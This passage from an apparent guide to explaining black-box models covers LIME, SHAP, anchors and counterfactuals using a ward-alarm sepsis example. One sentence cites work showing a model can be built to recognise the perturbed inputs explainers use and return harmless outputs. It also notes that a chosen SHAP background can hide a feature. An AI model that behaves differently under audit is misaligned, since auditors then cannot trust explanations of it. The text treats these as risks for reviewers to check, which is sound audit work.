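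Garreau and von Luxburg proved that with enough samples the coefficients settle at values that a formula can predict. For a very large width and p ranges per column, the coefficient of column j is

β_j = p/(p − 1) × (mean output when column j is in the patient's range − mean output overall)

For P in the ward-alarm model, this gives 2 × (0.45 − 0.35) = 0.20, as before.

The theory is partly reassuring. If the model is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and columns the model ignores get zero, apart from sampling noise. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives similar formulas for text and finds the explanations meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that for smooth models the coefficients resemble integrated gradients summed over each superpixel. Integrated gradients is a model-specific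 method that adds up a network's slopes between a blank image and the real one, so LIME can approximate its results without access to the network's internals.

But a coefficient is a contrast between the patient's range and everything outside it, not a slope. Suppose breathing rate, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is evenly spread among patients, and the score rises steadily by 1 over that span. A patient in the top quarter gets a coefficient of 0.50, one in the third quarter gets 0.17 and one in the second gets −0.17, even though the model treats breathing rate the same way for all three. The coefficient for the second quarter is negative because the samples outside that quarter have higher breathing rates on average than those inside it.

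In *Explaining the Explainer*, an earlier analysis of a simplified LIME, Garreau and von Luxburg showed that this contrast can vanish. They explained the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, in which two of ten inputs matter equally. With a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, but with a width of 0.53, the second was zero and the first was not. One setting, chosen deliberately or by accident, can therefore remove an important input from an explanation. They also proved that the surrogate's prediction for the explained case generally differs from the model's, however many samples LIME uses.

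### Ranges and segments

Because LIME replaces each number with a range, two patients in the same ranges get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. Suppose the top quarter for lactate begins at 2.4 mmol/L and a model's risk score jumps at 4.0. Patients at 2.5 and 6.0 may have very different scores, but both will receive the coefficient for "lactate above 2.4". Patients at 2.3 and 2.5 may receive quite different explanations, even if the model gives them the same score.

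For models that divide the inputs into boxes, such as decision trees, Garreau and von Luxburg found artefacts that can make the explanation misleading. This matters for the second Epic sepsis model, which is a large ensemble of such trees. An analyst can ask the software for tenths instead of quarters, turn the ranges off, or draw samples around the patient instead of around the average, but each of these changes what the coefficients mean.

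For images, LIME can only separate the effects of features that the segmentation algorithm puts in different superpixels. If one superpixel covers both the edge of a lung and a hospital's marker, the two share a single coefficient. The superpixels may also change between runs, because the software picks a random seed for the segmentation unless the user sets one. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, includes DSEG-LIME, which replaces the usual segmentation with a hierarchical, data-driven one.

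### Variation between runs

LIME uses random samples, so a second run gives slightly different coefficients. For the ward-alarm patient with equal weights, the standard error of each coefficient is about 0.2/√n, where n is the number of samples, or 0.03 with 50 samples and 0.003 with 5,000. The coefficients vary because the surrogate fits imperfectly, and each run happens to include more of some points it fits badly than of others. If the model had no LP term, every run with enough different samples would return identical coefficients.

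Using more samples reduces the variation between runs but not the local model's misfit. A million samples would reproduce P = 0.20 almost exactly but would still not show the LP term. Fixing the random seed makes a single result repeatable, but it also hides how much the result would change with another seed.

The problem grows with the number of components. *GLIME* (2023) proves that LIME converges with a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of components. This upper bound is very pessimistic, and LIME often converges with far fewer samples. But 1,000 samples, the default for images, cover very few of the possible ways to switch 50 superpixels on or off.

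Several successors choose the samples differently:

- GLIME draws nearby samples more often, where LIME draws them from everywhere and gives the distant ones low weights.
- BayesLIME treats the coefficients as uncertain and reports an interval for each. It queries the model where the surrogate's predictions are least certain, without considering how far a candidate sample is from the case.
- EAGLE, which Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026) proposed in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, also looks for uncertainty but multiplies it by the closeness weight. It starts with 10 samples, then repeatedly picks the 10 most informative from a pool of 1,000 candidates.
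- SMILE, proposed with safety in mind, changes how LIME measures closeness and compares distributions instead of individual values.

Chugh and colleagues reran nine methods on 50 cases from each of six datasets, with 500 queries per explanation. For each pair of runs, they compared the two lists of the five most important features and divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. Two runs that share four of their five features score 0.67. The table shows the average scores for five of the methods, including Tilia, which fits a shallow decision tree instead of a linear formula.

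| Dataset | LIME | GLIME | BayesLIME | Tilia | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| German Credit | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Adult Income | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Magic (telescope signals) | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

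On these figures, LIME typically changes about one of its top five features between runs. EAGLE was more stable than LIME on every dataset, while BayesLIME improved little on LIME. GLIME, which was designed for stability, was less stable than LIME on five datasets but the most stable method on the sixth. These results come from EAGLE's developers and don't settle the ranking. The comparison also put LIME at a disadvantage on tabular data, because it used 500 queries, a tenth of LIME's default.

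EAGLE makes more sense for a slow model, or for a vendor's service that charges by the query, than for a fast model. It matched BayesLIME's precision, measured by how far the uncertainty about the coefficients had shrunk, with 310 to 390 queries instead of 500. On COMPAS, however, an explanation with 500 queries took EAGLE 8.16 seconds, BayesLIME 14.56 seconds and LIME 0.11 seconds. An analyst with a fast model could run LIME about 70 times in the time EAGLE needs and combine the samples.

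The intervals from BayesLIME and EAGLE rest on the assumption that the model is linear near the case, apart from random noise. The ward-alarm model is not linear, because of the LP term. With a wide kernel and many samples, the interval for P would close in on about 0.20 and exclude the occlusion value of 0.40. A narrow interval means that another run would give a similar answer, not that the surrogate describes the model.

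### Settings and checks to record

Reproducing a LIME explanation requires the settings below, the software version, the training set supplied to LIME and the exact model output being explained. If LIME explains the ward alarm (coded as 1 or 0) instead of the score, equal weighting gives coefficients of 0.50 for L, 0 for B and 0.50 for P, with an R-squared of 0.67.

| Setting | Default for tables | Default for images |
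|---|---|---|
| Components | Quarters of each numerical column | Superpixels |
| Kernel width | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | 0.25 |
| Distance | Euclidean | Cosine |
| Samples | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Surrogate | Ridge regression | Ridge regression |
| Features in the explanation | Up to 10 | Up to 100,000 |
| Random seed | Not fixed | Not fixed, for sampling or segmentation |

The software also returns the R-squared and the surrogate's prediction for the explained case. The analyst should report both, along with the model's own output. For the ward-alarm patient at the default width, the surrogate gives 0.73 and the model 0.80. If the fit is poor, a different surrogate may describe the model better. In this example, adding a single LP term makes the fit exact.

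The analyst should also repeat the explanation with several seeds and at least two widths, and report the spread of each coefficient. If P's coefficient ranges from 0.20 to 0.40 as the width changes, P's effect probably depends on another input. If the analyst keeps the perturbed samples and their outputs, a reviewer can refit the surrogate at any width without querying the model again. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) mentions that a model can be built to recognise perturbed inputs and give harmless outputs for them. The saved samples and outputs also help the reviewer look for this.

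An occlusion test is worth running before anyone acts on a coefficient. It takes one more query, changes only P, and gives 0.40 regardless of the kernel width the analyst chose.

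## Dividing the prediction among the inputs: Shapley values and SHAP

The occlusion values for the ward-alarm patient add up to 1.10, although the patient scores only 0.70 more than an all-zero record. Shapley values divide exactly that 0.70 among the three inputs. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to share a joint profit among players who contributed different amounts. In an explanation, the inputs are the players and the model's score is the profit. SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, is the best-known version for machine-learning models.

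### Averaging over every order of entry

The calculation starts from a background record, here a patient with all three inputs at 0 and a score of 0.10. It replaces the background values with the patient's own values one at a time, and credits each input with the resulting change in the score. The credit depends on the order. If L is replaced before P, L adds 0.20 and P then adds 0.40. If P is replaced first, it adds nothing, because the term 0.40LP is still zero, and L later adds 0.60. Since there is no reason to prefer one order, an input's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders.

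| Order of entry | Credit to L | Credit to B | Credit to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, B, P | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| L, P, B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| B, L, P | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| B, P, L | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| P, L, B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| P, B, L | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The credits in each row add up to 0.70, so their averages do too. The same procedure works on the slide with two tumours, where occlusion gave each tumour a value near zero. Whichever tumour enters first gets all the credit, so each gets half on average.

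With M inputs there are M! orders, but an input's credit depends only on which inputs entered before it, not on their sequence. Grouping the orders accordingly gives the usual formula:

φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set. v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the patient's values and the rest have background values. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S enter before j. For three inputs, the share is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single input and 1/3 for the pair. The Shapley value of P is therefore ⅓ × 0 + ⅙ × 0.40 + ⅙ × 0 + ⅓ × 0.40 = 0.20.

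### The axioms

Averaging over orders may look arbitrary, but it follows from four requirements. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list them as follows:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the difference between the patient's score and the background score.
- Symmetry: two inputs that add the same amount to every set of other inputs get the same value.
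- Dummy: an input that never adds anything gets zero.
- Linearity: if a score is the sum of two parts, an input's value is the sum of its values for the parts.

Only the Shapley value meets all four conditions. The conditions also determine the patient's values without averaging. Linearity lets the analyst treat 0.20L, 0.10B and 0.40LP separately. Only L affects the first term and only B affects the second, so they receive 0.20 and 0.10 respectively. L and P are interchangeable in the third term, so each receives half of its 0.40.

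LIME doesn't satisfy efficiency. At its default kernel width, its surrogate gave this patient 0.73 instead of 0.80. Aas and colleagues add that Shapley values explain how a prediction differs from the average over everyone, while LIME explains how it differs from an average over similar cases.

Linearity is the weakest of the four requirements. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) note that game theorists have called the corresponding axiom "mathematically convenient". They describe an alternative without it, which gives zero to inputs that never matter and divides the total equally among the others. For the ward-alarm patient, L, B and P would each get 0.233. This is less useful, but Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative for some models that multiply their inputs.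 If the inputs to such a model are independent and each averages zero, every input gets the same value, even if one is far larger than the rest.

The axioms also don't guarantee that a Shapley value equals the effect of changing an input. Without the portable X-ray, the same patient scores 0.40 and the alarm doesn't sound. But a nurse who subtracted P's 0.20 from the patient's score of 0.80 would get 0.60, and might conclude that the alarm would still have sounded. Kumar and colleagues point out that the effect of changing one input is only one of the contributions in the average. The sign of a Shapley value can also mislead. In their example, the score is 2 − (x − 1)² and its average is 0. A person with x = 1 scores 2, so the Shapley value of x is +2, but raising x would lower the score.

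Other objections concern what we can infer from correctly computed values. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, show small decision trees in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, prove that the values are uninformative for decision trees in general.

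### The choice of background

The axioms apply to a game, and a model becomes a game only when someone defines the value function v(S). Defining it requires choosing which values replace the inputs outside S, and this choice can remove the spurious feature from the explanation.

Suppose the background patient has normal lactate and normal breathing but did have a portable X-ray. This patient also scores 0.10, so there is still 0.70 to divide. But P is now 1 in both records, so replacing it does not change the prediction. L receives 0.60, B receives 0.10 and P receives 0, although the model depends on staff concern exactly as before.

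The table shows the Shapley values for the same ward-alarm patient against several backgrounds. When there are many background patients, v(S) is the average score over all of them, and each input's Shapley value is the average of the values computed against each background patient separately.

| Background | Background score | L | B | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs at 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
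| Portable X-ray only | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| High lactate and fast breathing, no X-ray | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| All eight kinds of patient equally | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Mixed patients, four in five with a portable X-ray | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

All five rows are correct. They differ because each explains why this patient scores 0.80 rather than the score of a different background. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the way people explain an event by contrasting it with something that didn't happen. They also warn that an average can be an odd contrast, since there may be no case with the average score. For example, no ward-alarm patient can score 0.35.

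A hospital might well take its background data from intensive care, where nearly everyone has a portable X-ray. P would then almost disappear from the explanations, even if nobody meant to hide it. A developer could also choose such a background on purpose (see the section on misleading explanations). An analyst who suspects a particular feature should include background patients who lack it.

The background matters even more for a missed patient. The patient with high lactate, fast breathing and no X-ray scores 0.40. P gets zero against an all-zero background, since neither record has an X-ray. It gets −0.15 against all eight kinds of patient. It gets −0.40 against a patient who triggered the alarm and differs only in having an X-ray, which is the whole difference between their scores. An incident investigator would want the last comparison, because it shows that the missing X-ray kept the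 alarm from sounding.

A mixed background can also give a value to an input that has no effect on the patient's score. A patient with normal lactate, fast breathing and a portable X-ray scores 0.20, and would score the same without the X-ray. With all eight kinds of patient as the background, however, P gets 0.05. This value comes from the orders in which P enters before L, when the average still includes background patients with high lactate.

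### Kernel SHAP

Going through every order of entry quickly becomes impractical, so programs use a shortcut. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that a weighted linear regression much like LIME's can produce Shapley values. Their method, Kernel SHAP, has four steps:

1. Choose sets of inputs that keep the patient's values.
2. For each set S, fill in the other inputs from the background records, run the model on every filled-in record and average the outputs. The average is v(S).
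3. Give each set a weight that depends on its size.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts v(S) from which inputs are in S. Its intercept must equal the background score, and its coefficients must add up to the difference between the patient's score and the background score.

The coefficients are the Shapley values if the regression includes every set and uses the weights

π(S) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|)]

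where C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. For ten inputs, a set of one or nine gets a weight of 0.1, while a set of five gets about 0.0014. Small sets show what an input does nearly alone, and large ones show what it adds when nearly everything else is present. LIME's weights, by contrast, only fall with distance from the patient. For the empty set and the full set, the formula for π(S) gives an infinite weight, which is why the fitted formula must match those two scores exactly.

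With three inputs, all six intermediate sets have a weight of 1/3. The regression for the ward-alarm patient gives

g = 0.10 + 0.40L + 0.10B + 0.20P

LIME with equal weights gave the same three coefficients but an intercept of 0. The coefficients agree because the model's only joint effect involves two inputs. If the last term were 0.40LBP, which involves all three inputs, Kernel SHAP would credit each input with 0.133 from that term, while equally weighted LIME would credit each with only 0.10. The LIME credits would then add up to 0.30, not the 0.40 that the term contributes.

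An exact calculation requires v(S) for all 2^M sets, which is 1,024 sets for 10 inputs and more than a billion for 30. The model must run once per background record for each set, so 10 inputs and 100 background records take about 100,000 runs. Aas and colleagues put the practical limit for exact values at around ten inputs. Beyond that, Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of the sets. TreeSHAP is much faster for tree-based models, but it is model-specific because it needs access to the trees.

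### Marginal and conditional values

Once the background contains many patients, there are two ways to fill in the missing inputs. The marginal approach takes them from all background records, whatever the patient's known values are:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The conditional approach takes them only from records that match the patient on the inputs in S:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S]

Here x_S stands for the patient's values in S, X_rest for the other inputs and E for an average. Many papers call the first approach interventional and the second observational. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, says the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

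If all inputs are independent, the two approaches agree. The simplest case where they differ is a model f = L whose data also contain D, an exact duplicate of L that the model ignores. L and D both equal 1 for half the patients, so the average score is 0.5. For a patient with L = D = 1, fixing L raises the average to 1 under either approach.

Under the marginal approach, fixing D changes nothing because L still varies freely, so L gets 0.5 and D gets 0. Under the conditional approach, fixing D also raises the average to 1, because every record with D = 1 has L = 1. Whichever input is fixed first is credited with the whole 0.5, so averaging over the two orders gives L and D 0.25 each.

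Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this example to argue for marginal values. They distinguish a patient's real properties from the numbers entered into the program. The numbers cause the output, whatever the causal relations between the properties, and a person can change one number without changing the others. They conclude that an explanation of the program should break the correlations between inputs. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones as an approximation, assuming that the inputs are independent. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal averages were the right choice and that attempts to improve the approximation are mistaken.

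Aas and colleagues tried this. They wanted v(S) to be the best guess of the model's output that someone could make by knowing only the inputs in S and using the correlations. They proposed several ways to estimate the conditional averages. One assumes that the inputs follow a multivariate bell curve. Another weights each training record by how closely it matches the patient on the inputs in S. This second method worked very well when S contained few inputs and less well when it contained many.

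Aas and colleagues tested standard Kernel SHAP on a linear model with three equally correlated inputs, and it was less accurate than all the alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05. They defined the correct answer as the conditional value, so their result shows that Kernel SHAP approximates conditional values poorly, but it can't show that conditional values describe the model better.

The ward where L always equals P shows why this matters for safety. Suppose half its patients have both high lactate and a portable X-ray, the other half have neither, and half of each group breathe fast. The table gives the values for the patient with L = B = P = 1 under the three models that make the same predictions for everyone in the ward. B's value is 0.05 in every case.

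| Model | Marginal L | Marginal P | Conditional L | Conditional P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 + 0.20L + 0.10B + 0.40LP (the ward-alarm model) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 + 0.20L + 0.10B + 0.40P | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 + 0.60L + 0.10B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Conditional values are the same for all the models, because they depend only on scores for records that occur, and the models agree on all of those. They give P 0.15 even in the model that ignores it. Restricted shuffling also failed to distinguish the models, but it gave P zero, even in the models that use it. Only the marginal values show which models would score a patient with high lactate and no X-ray differently.

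Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. To test which values are truer to the model, they trained a logistic regression on loan data to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, and replaced the features with average values in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking had spread importance to correlated features that the model didn't use, and changing those doesn't affect the prediction.

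To test explanations that are true to the data, they took gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a sparse linear model, which tends to give weight to only one gene in a correlated group. Ranking genes by their average conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. This is useful to a researcher choosing genes for a laboratory test, who wants to find the relevant genes whether or not the model used them.

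But even here, Chen and colleagues found that a faster method worked about as well. They trained a different linear model that spreads weight over correlated genes and explained it with marginal values. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. They recommend being true to the model for most explanations.

Conditional values are still useful in safety work because they can reveal proxies. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of five-year mortality on survey data without body mass index. The model's conditional values still gave body mass index some importance because it is correlated with inputs such as waist circumference. A developer who has removed P from the ward alarm could check in the same way whether the remaining inputs still carry information about staff concern. Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary correlation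 analysis can also find such proxies.

Kumar and colleagues have reservations about both approaches. Marginal values require the model to score impossible records. If one input is the product of two others, nearly every substitution creates a record in which the product no longer matches its factors, and the model has learned little about such records. As with shuffled data, how much this matters for safety depends on whether the invented records could occur in use.

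Conditional values require an estimate for each of the 2^M sets, and they change with the number of columns. Suppose the ward's three inputs are independent and each equals 1 with probability 0.5. L, B and P then get 0.25, 0.05 and 0.15. If the data also contain a column that always equals P, such as a billing code for the X-ray, P and the billing code get 0.067 each, or 0.133 together, and L rises to 0.267. Two auditors explaining the same model with different column lists would therefore report different values for lactate and the X-ray. Marginal values would stay the same, with zero for the unused billing code.

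The marginal approach is therefore the better default for most safety questions, and anyone presenting an explanation should say which approach they used. Under either approach, the values describe the model rather than the disease. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, trained four models to identify people who had had a heart attack, using ten features and data from 1,500 people in the UK Biobank. The models had similar accuracy, but by SHAP values body mass index ranked third in importance in one model, seventh in another and last in the other two.

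### Sampling error and confidence intervals

When a program samples the orders or sets, the values vary between runs. For the ward-alarm patient and an all-zero background, P's contribution in a single random order is either 0.40 or 0, with equal probability. The average over n independent orders therefore has a standard error of 0.20/√n, which is 0.02 for 100 orders. Halving the error takes four times as many orders.

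Pairing each random order with its reverse reduces the error without extra computation. P enters after L in one order and before it in the other, and a single pair gives exactly 0.20. The result is exact because the model has no joint effects of three or more inputs.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, applied the same idea to sets by pairing each sampled set with its complement, the set of all other inputs. They found that this made Kernel SHAP converge considerably faster. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that pairing has an advantage in Kernel SHAP. In its example, the paired version was already very accurate on average with 256 samples.

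Kernel SHAP originally came with neither error estimates nor advice on how many sets to sample. It was also unclear whether its estimates were biased, meaning wrong on average. Covert and Lee built a provably unbiased version whose variance falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of sets sampled. With enough samples, its errors follow a bell curve, so a program can estimate the standard error and report a 95% interval of about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. They explained one prediction about a person's income 250 times with each version. The original had almost no bias and much lower variance, so they recommend it in practice. To estimate the original's uncertainty, they assume that its variance also falls as 1/n. This assumption is less secure than the theory for the unbiased version.

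Choosing the sets differently can also help. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) chose them by leverage scores, which measure how much each row of data, here a set of inputs, matters to a regression. Computing leverage scores usually requires the entire table, which would have about 2^M rows, but Musco and Witter proved that in this case the score depends only on the size of the set. Their method, Leverage SHAP, draws a size between 1 and M − 1 with equal probability and then a random set of that size. For ten inputs, it draws sets of five 11% of the time. Kernel SHAP's weights would draw sets of five only 7% of the time and single inputs 20% of the time.

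Leverage SHAP reduced the error by about half on average compared with the optimised Kernel SHAP in the SHAP library. It also came with a guarantee that the number of sets it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of inputs, roughly as M log M for M inputs, instead of doubling with each new input. Musco and Witter report that later work has established guarantees for Kernel SHAP as well.

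The guarantee limits the combined error over all inputs, not the percentage error for each one. Musco and Witter explain that guaranteeing a limit on each input's percentage error is computationally intractable in general. A regulator checking a claim that a model ignores staff concern could therefore miss a small but real value for P, because the error can hide it even when the explanation as a whole is accurate.

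The background records are a separate source of error. If they are a random sample in which each ward-alarm input equals 1 half the time, the value of P against 100 of them has a standard error of about 0.017, even when the program evaluates every set. With 10 records, the standard error is about 0.05, a third of the value of 0.15. An interval that covers only the sampling of sets omits this error, so an analyst should also repeat the explanation with fresh background samples. No interval covers the choice between kinds of background. For example, with enough samples, the interval against patients who all had portable X-rays would narrow around a value of zero.

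### Joint effects and long prompts

The 0.20 credited to P is half of an effect that P can produce only together with L. An interaction index reports such effects separately. For a pair of inputs i and j, the Shapley interaction index is a weighted average, over every set S of the other inputs, of

v(S with both) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

Against the all-zero background, this gives 0.70 − 0.30 − 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.40 for L and P when B is absent, and the same when B is present. The index is therefore 0.40, and it is zero for the other two pairs. Subtracting half of the index from each of the Shapley values for L and P leaves 0.20 for L alone, 0.10 for B alone and 0 for P alone. With the 0.40 for the pair, these add up to 0.70 and reproduce the model's formula. From these values, a nurse can work out that the alarm would not have sounded without the X-ray, which the ordinary Shapley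 values do not show.

The index also depends on the background. When the background is the patient with only a portable X-ray, the index for L and P is 0.70 − 0.70 − 0.10 + 0.10 = 0, so the joint effect disappears, as does P's Shapley value.

The number of possible joint effects grows quickly with the number of inputs. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, and the words in a 1,000-word language-model prompt form 499,500, before counting groups of three or more. SPEX, a method from 2025, handles inputs of about this length by assuming that only a few combinations matter. It hides words in patterns based on error-correcting codes, records the model's outputs and decodes which combinations had large effects. ProxySPEX, from the same year, needs about a tenth as many queries to the model. It fits an ensemble of decision trees to the outputs for the masked prompts and extracts the important combinations from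 the trees.

Since ProxySPEX relies on a surrogate, an analyst should check how well its trees predict the model's outputs for masked prompts that weren't used to fit them. The analyst also still has to choose a background, which determines what replaces the removed words. If words are simply deleted, removing "not" from an instruction leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Removing half the words leaves text unlike anything a user would write, and the explanation then partly reflects how the model reacts to such fragments.

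## Rules, counterfactuals and simple copies of the whole model

LIME and SHAP score the inputs. Three other kinds of explanation describe when the output changes. An anchor is a rule that nearly guarantees the output. A counterfactual is a similar case with a different output. A global surrogate is a simple model that approximates the black box over a whole population instead of near one case.

### Rules that keep the output fixed

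An explanation that assigns a weight to each word in "This is not bad" can lead a reader to expect "not" to count as positive in other sentences. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) therefore replaces the weights with a rule: if a text contains both "not" and "bad", the model almost always classifies it as positive. The rule does not apply to texts that lack either word.

Two numbers describe a rule A for a case x:

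precision(A) = share of the sampled cases meeting A that get the same output as x

coverage(A) = share of all sampled cases that meet A

For tabular data, the program creates each sample by keeping the values named in the rule and taking the rest of the row from another record. A rule counts as an anchor if its precision reaches a threshold τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. The table gives both numbers for the ward-alarm patient with L = B = P = 1, assuming that the inputs are independent and each equals 1 with probability 0.5.

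| Rule for "alarm" | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.25 | 1 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| L | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| P | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| L and P | 1 | 0.25 |
| L, B and P | 1 | 0.125 |

The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the program searches step by step:

1. Start with an empty rule, which every case meets.
2. Extend each surviving rule by one more condition that is true of the case.
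3. Sample cases that meet each new rule, run the model on them and estimate the rule's precision. Spend most of the samples on the rules that are hardest to rank.
4. Keep the ten most precise rules and return to step 2.
5. Stop when no extension could beat the coverage of the best anchor found so far, and return that anchor.

*MAnchors* (2025) notes that precision gradually rises and coverage falls as the rule grows. For the ward-alarm patient, the search finds "L and P" in the second round. Adding B would only halve the coverage. According to *A Sea of Words* (2022), the default software returns the shortest anchor instead of the one with the highest coverage, because calculating coverage can take a lot of computation.

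The sampling guarantees, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, that the rule's true precision is τ or higher. Ribeiro and colleagues set δ to 0.05. If every sample gives the same output, ruling out a precision below 0.95 with 95% confidence takes 59 samples, and more when the program compares many rules at once. An engineer who can tolerate only one exception in 1,000 needs about 3,000 samples.

*A Comparative Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2021) shows an anchor from health records for the prediction "Dead", with a precision of 0.96 and a coverage of 0.22. One in 25 sampled cases that meet this rule gets a different prediction, and the rule doesn't identify which ones. The precision measures agreement with the model, not how many of these patients died.

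Ribeiro and colleagues tested their rules on fresh records from three datasets, with three models for each. Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, sometimes just short of the target, and coverage ranged from 1.1% to 28.6%. They also asked 26 students to predict what a model would do on new cases, or to answer "I don't know". Depending on the task, 93% to 100% of the students' predictions were right after they saw one anchor, compared with 58% to 98% after one LIME explanation, although they attempted many more predictions with LIME.

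Anchors suit operating limits, which state when people can or cannot rely on a system. In the ward-alarm example, the most useful limit comes from the missed patient with L = B = 1 and P = 0. The anchor for this patient is "no portable X-ray, so no alarm", with precision 1 and coverage 0.50. This one-line rule shows the fault, and an engineer can verify it by checking all four possible records without an X-ray.

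The choice of patients to sample can hide the model's reliance on the X-ray, as the choice of background can for Shapley values. In an intensive care unit where 96% of patients have a portable X-ray, "high lactate" alone has a precision of 0.96 and covers more cases than "high lactate and a portable X-ray", so the search would return the shorter rule. On a ward where one patient in five has a portable X-ray, that rule would have a precision of only 0.2.

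Rare outputs cause a related problem. If 3% of patients trigger the alarm, a rule with no conditions predicts "no alarm" with a precision of 0.97, and a search that accepted this rule would explain nothing. Predictions that are rare or close to the model's decision boundary may need long rules that cover almost nobody. *Anchors* gives an example with nine conditions, for a person whose chance of a high income the model put at 57%.

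Like LIME, anchors need ranges for numerical inputs, and the Alan Turing Institute warns that these can create arbitrary thresholds. Suppose a model's alarm starts at a lactate of 4.0 mmol/L, but the range begins at 2.4, as in the earlier example. If only 4% of the sampled patients above 2.4 are below 4.0, the rule "lactate above 2.4, so alarm" has a precision of 0.96 and passes, even though it is wrong for every patient between the two values. An engineer should query the model on both sides of such a limit before anyone writes it into a manual.

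### Counterfactuals

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals for people affected by automated decisions. For example, a bank could tell a rejected applicant that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. Such a statement is true of the model, because anyone can enter the changed case and see the result. To find one, Wachter and colleagues solve

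arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original case, x′ the counterfactual, y′ the desired output and d a distance. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues used gradient descent, which needs access to the model's internals. With query access alone, a program can use random or evolutionary search, or try every case if there are few.

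For the patient with L = B = P = 1, two of the single changes in the occlusion test silence the alarm. Setting L to 0 gives a score of 0.20, and setting P to 0 gives a score of 0.40. A tool that returns only the change to lactate (L) gives a true and medically sensible answer, but does not reveal the fault.

The change the tool returns may depend on the target y′, a setting that is easy to overlook. Both changes alter one input, so they are equally close to the patient if all inputs are weighted equally. If y′ is 0, the first term of the formula favours the change to lactate, because 0.20 is closer to 0 than 0.40 is. If y′ is the alarm threshold of 0.5, it favours removing the X-ray.

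The distance matters as much. Wachter and colleagues trained a neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One white student had a grade average of 3.7, an exam score of 48.0 and an above-average prediction. They looked for the closest student with an average prediction, using three distances:

| Distance | Grade average | Exam score |
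|---|---|---|
| Squared differences | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared differences, each divided by the input's standard deviation | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Absolute differences, each divided by the input's median absolute deviation | 3.7 | 32.4 |

The impossible negative grade average appears because grades span a much smaller range than exam scores, so even a huge change in grades adds little to the distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest starting with the third distance, which tends to give short explanations that change few inputs. The median absolute deviation is the typical distance of an input's values from their median. For a yes/no input, it is zero whenever more than half the records share a value. If four in five patients had a portable X-ray, the formula would divide by zero for P, and a program that treated the result as infinite would never suggest changing P.

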